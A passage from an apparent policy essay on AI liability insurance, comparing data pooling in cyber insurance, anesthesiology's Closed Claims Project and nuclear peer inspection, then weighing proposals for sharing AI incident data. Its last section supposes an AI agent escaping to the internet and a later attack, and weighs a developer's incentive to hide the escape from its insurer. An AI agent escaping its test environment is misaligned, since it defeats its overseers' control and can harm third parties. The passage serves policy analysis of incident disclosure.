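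AI claims don't fit into this system yet. If an insurer pays for an AI agent's mistake under an ordinary liability policy and no code marks the claim as AI-related, the statistical agent cannot separate it from other claims. This would be the usual case, because most cover for AI agents is silent. Specialty insurers also sell many new kinds of policy as "surplus lines", under looser state rules that generally do not require these statistics.

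Trout and colleagues propose a common set of fields for AI incidents, including the type of system, the type of harm, the estimated loss and the root cause. Their preliminary list has no field for how much the customer used the AI, so an insurer would have to link it to separate usage records to calculate a loss cost. Trout and colleagues also suggest that state regulators ask insurers how many AI policies they have sold, what premiums they charged and what losses they had. These figures would be easy to collect and would show whether AI cover was profitable, but not which systems were safe.

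### Why cyber insurers waited until 2021

Cyber insurers have had the McCarran–Ferguson exemption since they sold their first policies in the late 1990s, but for two decades they mostly kept their claims data to themselves. CISA's *Assessment of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2019), a draft by the agency's economists, gives an idea of how much data they withheld. The two commercial databases with the most cost information held about 1,200 and 1,500 claims, gathered over several years, while insurers received 9,017 cyber claims in 2017 alone.

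Trout and colleagues attribute insurers' reluctance to pool data to competition, because an insurer in a new market can earn unusually high returns by covering risks nobody else knows how to price. The insurer with the most data also gains the least from pooling. If one insurer has data on 500 claims and five others have data on 50 each, the large insurer contributes 500 and receives 250, while each small one contributes 50 and receives 700. Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, built an exchange that combined cyber insurers' data and returned summaries to them. Only six companies had joined shortly before 2021, according to Verisk's *Four Ways Aggregated Cyber Data Can Help the London Market*.

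Ransomware then made cyber insurance much less profitable. Insurers' cyber losses rose from 45% of premiums in 2019 to 68% in 2020, and the average payment on a standalone policy more than doubled to $358,000, according to IA Magazine's *7 Major Carriers Form Company to Tackle Cyber Risk*. In June 2021, AIG, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb, The Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Travelers founded CyberAcuView to pool their data. Insurance Journal's *7 Major Cyber Insurers Form Company to Coordinate Cyber Analysis, Risk Mitigation* (2021) reports that the company would work under strict antitrust review, so it evidently still needed legal oversight despite the exemption.

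CyberAcuView now collects data from insurers with about 40% to 50% of the US cyber market, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*. Insurers must contribute data to receive any, the same rule that made sharing worthwhile in the earlier game between two developers. The pooled data also support a public index of cyber events that cost the industry more than $500 million. Investors can use such an index to take on part of the risk of a catastrophe.

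The timing suggests that insurers started sharing after bad years made their private data look less valuable. Trout and colleagues hope AI insurers will start sooner, because AI data go out of date within months and insurers therefore gain little by keeping them private. But if the data lose value that quickly, other insurers also gain less by receiving them.

### The repository that never opened

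The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to get data from companies that suffered cyberattacks. At DHS's *Insurance Industry Working Session* (2014), participants said companies told their insurers about incidents but were afraid to report them publicly. In February 2015 the department formed a working group of insurers and corporate security officers to plan a repository that both could use.

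The group published three papers that year. DHS's *The Value Proposition for a Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2015) describes a voluntary, anonymous system that would help companies compare themselves with their peers and help insurers set prices. DHS's *Establishing Community-Relevant Data Categories in Support of a Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2015) lists 16 categories of data, including which security controls had failed and what the incident cost. A company would describe itself only by its industry and rough size, and could leave out even those. It could update its report as it learned more. The group's sample cases included a near miss.

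Matt Shabat, who led the project, said in Nextgov's *The Government Wants a Thriving Cyber Insurance Market* (2017) that existing sources rarely combined data on which protections a company had, which of them failed, and how much the failure cost. With all three, an insurer could work out how much money a particular safeguard saves. No public source combines them for AI agents.

DHS's *Overcoming Perceived Obstacles to Sharing into a Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2015) shows how hard it would be to persuade companies to share incident data. Companies worried that a large incident would be recognizable even if the report didn't name the company involved. Anonymity strong enough to prevent this might make it impossible to check whether a report was true. The paper suggests that administrators vet each contributor, assign its reports random codes, and move them by hand between two separate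 servers. Companies also feared that if even anonymous data revealed the cost of an industry's most common incidents, insurers could raise premiums for the whole industry or stop covering those incidents.

By 2017 the group was preparing a trial with invented data. Two years later CISA's economists wrote that the project still had no prototype and had gathered no data because it had run into the same obstacles as private efforts. Nobody had taken responsibility for running the repository. The 2015 papers said that no federal agency planned to build or manage it, and the working group agreed that the government should not own it. Contributors would also have had to wait for better insurance, since Shabat expected that the repository would need 10 to 15 years of data to affect the market.

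The idea of a federal repository for cyber insurance data keeps coming back. In late 2023, CISA announced in *Cybersecurity Insurance and Data Analysis Working Group Re-Envisioned* that it would restart the group with Stanford researchers, who would match anonymous loss data to security controls. There is no public sign of results. In March 2025 the government abolished the advisory council under which the original group had met, and three months later the research organization RAND proposed another federal repository, according to Livesay (2025), in *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*.

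CyberAcuView had a much easier task because its members already had the claims data. An AI repository that depends on developers' reports will be more like the DHS project.

### What anesthesiologists learned from old claims

The Closed Claims Project is the best-known case of insurers' records making an activity safer. American anesthesiologists faced steep malpractice premiums in the 1970s and 1980s, and their professional society began the project in 1985. Anesthesiologists read the files of closed malpractice cases at insurers' offices and used a standard form to record what had gone wrong, without names. In an early analysis, the reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented almost a third of the injuries. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anesthesiologists who adopted the recommended practices.

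Several features made this work. The cases were over, so candid analysis could not affect their outcome. Doctors did the analysis and their own society turned it into standards, which probably made the advice easier to accept. Breathing also fails in much the same way in anesthetized patients everywhere, so the same monitor could help in every hospital.

The evidence that the project saved lives is weaker than the project's reputation suggests. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that the project and insurers' other efforts are widely regarded as a major cause. But the society adopted national monitoring standards in 1986, a year after the project began, and hospitals were already buying better monitors. The size of the fall is also disputed. In 2002 the anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse found about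 1 anesthesia-related death per 13,000 procedures in two hospital networks.

Trout and colleagues also cite a fall in the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage, from 56% in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. The share could have fallen because severe injuries became rarer or because patients filed more claims for minor ones. Like the AI incident databases, the project had no count of procedures that went well. It was very good at showing how patients came to harm, and old AI claims are likely to show, at most, how harm happened.

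### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where nobody had received a clear warning about the earlier event, and part of the reactor core melted.

The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO collects incident reports and sends the lessons to every plant. About every two years, it sends a team that includes engineers from other operators to inspect each plant and give it a confidential grade. Operators also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators it insures. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and gives those with good grades a discount.

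Nuclear operators have strong reasons to care how their peers perform. If one plant has an expensive accident, the others help to pay for it through NEIL. Under federal law, they can also owe more than $100 million per reactor toward the public's losses from an accident elsewhere. An accident can also turn the public and regulators against all of them. When INPO began, most operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they could be fairly open with one another. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and none of them has to pay for a rival's accident.

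Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents have declined sharply since Three Mile Island, and that nuclear insurers now keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. Keeping more of the risk is good evidence that insurers believe in the improvement. We can't tell from either fact how much of the improvement came from INPO, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Peer inspection also has limits. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that years of inspections had missed.

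### The proposals for AI

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database, modeled on CyberAcuView, that combines their own records with public reports. They doubt this will be enough, because persuasion is unlikely to make developers share near misses that could hurt their reputations, so they also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. CSIS favors the two-track NIST database described earlier.

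Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who co-wrote the study of how lawyers shape cyber investigations, want regulators to require companies to supply standardized data. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a public EU registry of incidents. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, modeled partly on the nuclear industry.

| Proposal | Who supplies the data | What an insurer would see | Main weakness |
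|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' shared database | Insurers | Pooled claims and incidents, probably only if it contributes | Misses failures that nobody tells an insurer about |
| NIST database | Developers and deployers, mostly by choice | Figures on how often losses occur and what they cost | Voluntary reports can't produce reliable rates |
| Mandatory standardized data | Companies that regulators select | Comparable records from every company | Gives companies no reason to be candid |
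| Public EU registry | Companies operating in the EU | Whatever the public sees | Plaintiffs and rivals see it too |
| Developers' mutual | Its members | Detailed reports, for the mutual alone | Too few members to spread a very large loss |

The groups behind these proposals have interests in them. The AI insurer AIUC, which led the coalition report by Trout and colleagues, would gain from better data and a larger market. Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed private verifiers of AI systems, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends that governments license such verifiers. A Fathom staff member also co-wrote the coalition report. Independent evidence from cyber insurance supports pooling claims, so the case for it does not depend on trusting either group. The coalition's prediction that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 has less independent support.

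A mutual would change developers' incentives the most. If six developers shared losses equally and one of them caused $1.2 billion of damage, each of the other five would pay $200 million. Each developer would therefore want to know about the others' near misses and have a good reason to insist on inspections. But the safest developer might refuse to share losses with the most reckless one, and a company as large as Google can pay for most accidents itself. Nuclear operators joined their mutual, NEIL, after they learned from an accident how much of their own risk was uninsured.

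China's government could avoid some of these bargaining problems by telling insurers what to do. CSIS writes that the government has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses cheaper, more available and more effective, as part of a policy to speed up AI adoption. It could, for example, order the state-controlled insurer PICC to share claims data with its competitors. That would solve the problem of competition between insurers, but a government that wants businesses to adopt AI quickly may also prefer low premiums to accurate ones. CSIS advises the United States against copying China's approach.

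### When a report raises the premium

Suppose OpenAI's leaders had known in late May 2026 that an agent had reached the internet. Suppose also that telling its insurer would have raised OpenAI's premium by $2 million a year for three years. OpenAI would have saved $6 million by staying silent, and the insurer would have lost its best chance to prevent the July attack.

One solution is to give insurers only aggregate data. OpenAI would report the escape to an intermediary that publishes one combined rate for six developers. If insurers then raised everyone's premium equally to collect the same $6 million, OpenAI would pay $1 million. It would have much less reason to hide the escape, though still some. In a pool of 1,000 deployers, each one's share would be only $6,000, so this approach suits everyday failures such as wrong refunds.

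The same arithmetic gives each developer less reason to prevent escapes. OpenAI would pay a sixth of the extra premium that its own failure caused, and five rivals would pay the rest. A careful developer might drop its insurance instead of subsidizing the others. The insurer would also not know which developer to visit, and could do nothing about OpenAI's test environment before July.

*Delayed* access would let insurers read the full report after, say, two years. If an insurer looks back three years when it sets a price, the escape could affect only one annual premium, and reporting it would cost OpenAI $2 million instead of $6 million. Delay did little harm in anesthesiology, where people could still learn from a ten-year-old accident, but it would do more in AI. The insurer would read about the escape in May 2028, almost two years after the attack. By then, at the pace of progress cited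 earlier, agents would be completing tasks 64 times as long.

Insurers could instead make disclosure a *condition of coverage*. Applicants already have to answer insurers' questions truthfully, and an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if an important answer was false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the policy. For a developer with $300 million of cover, about what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, hiding an escape would save $6 million but put the whole $300 million at risk. Hiding it would lose the developer money on average if there were more than a 2% chance that it would both suffer a loss that large and have the omission discovered by its insurer.

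Of the three approaches, only this one would give the insurer OpenAI's report in time to act on it. But the warning had not reached the leaders who handled the related incident in July, so whoever signed an application in June might honestly have left it out. California law lets an insurer cancel a policy even for unintentional concealment, so OpenAI and its insurer could have disputed whether one team's knowledge counted as the company's. The rule would at least give a developer a reason to search its records before renewing its policy.

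A developer can also look for an insurer that asks fewer questions. CISA's economists cite a 2018 survey in which most insurance brokers had not seen insurers scrutinize applicants more closely after a series of major cyberattacks, because insurers were competing hard for customers. A developer rich enough to cover its own losses can do without insurance. Making disclosure a condition of coverage will therefore work best for deployers and smaller developers whose customers insist that they be insured.

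An insurer could weaken the conflict by promising not to raise the premium for a near miss that the developer reports promptly. This promise would be a use limit like the FAA's, but in a private contract. The insurer could still ask the developer to fix the problem and would still charge more after an incident that harmed someone. Under such a contract, OpenAI could have reported the escape in May without raising its premium, and would have put its cover at risk by hiding it.

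The insurer might well agree to this. It would give up $2 million a year in higher premiums, but if the report led to a repair that cut the yearly chance of a $300 million loss by one percentage point, it would save $3 million a year on average. The promise alone would not be enough, because a developer would be tempted to call a harmful incident a near miss. The contract would need a clear boundary between the two, such as whether an agent had entered someone else's system.
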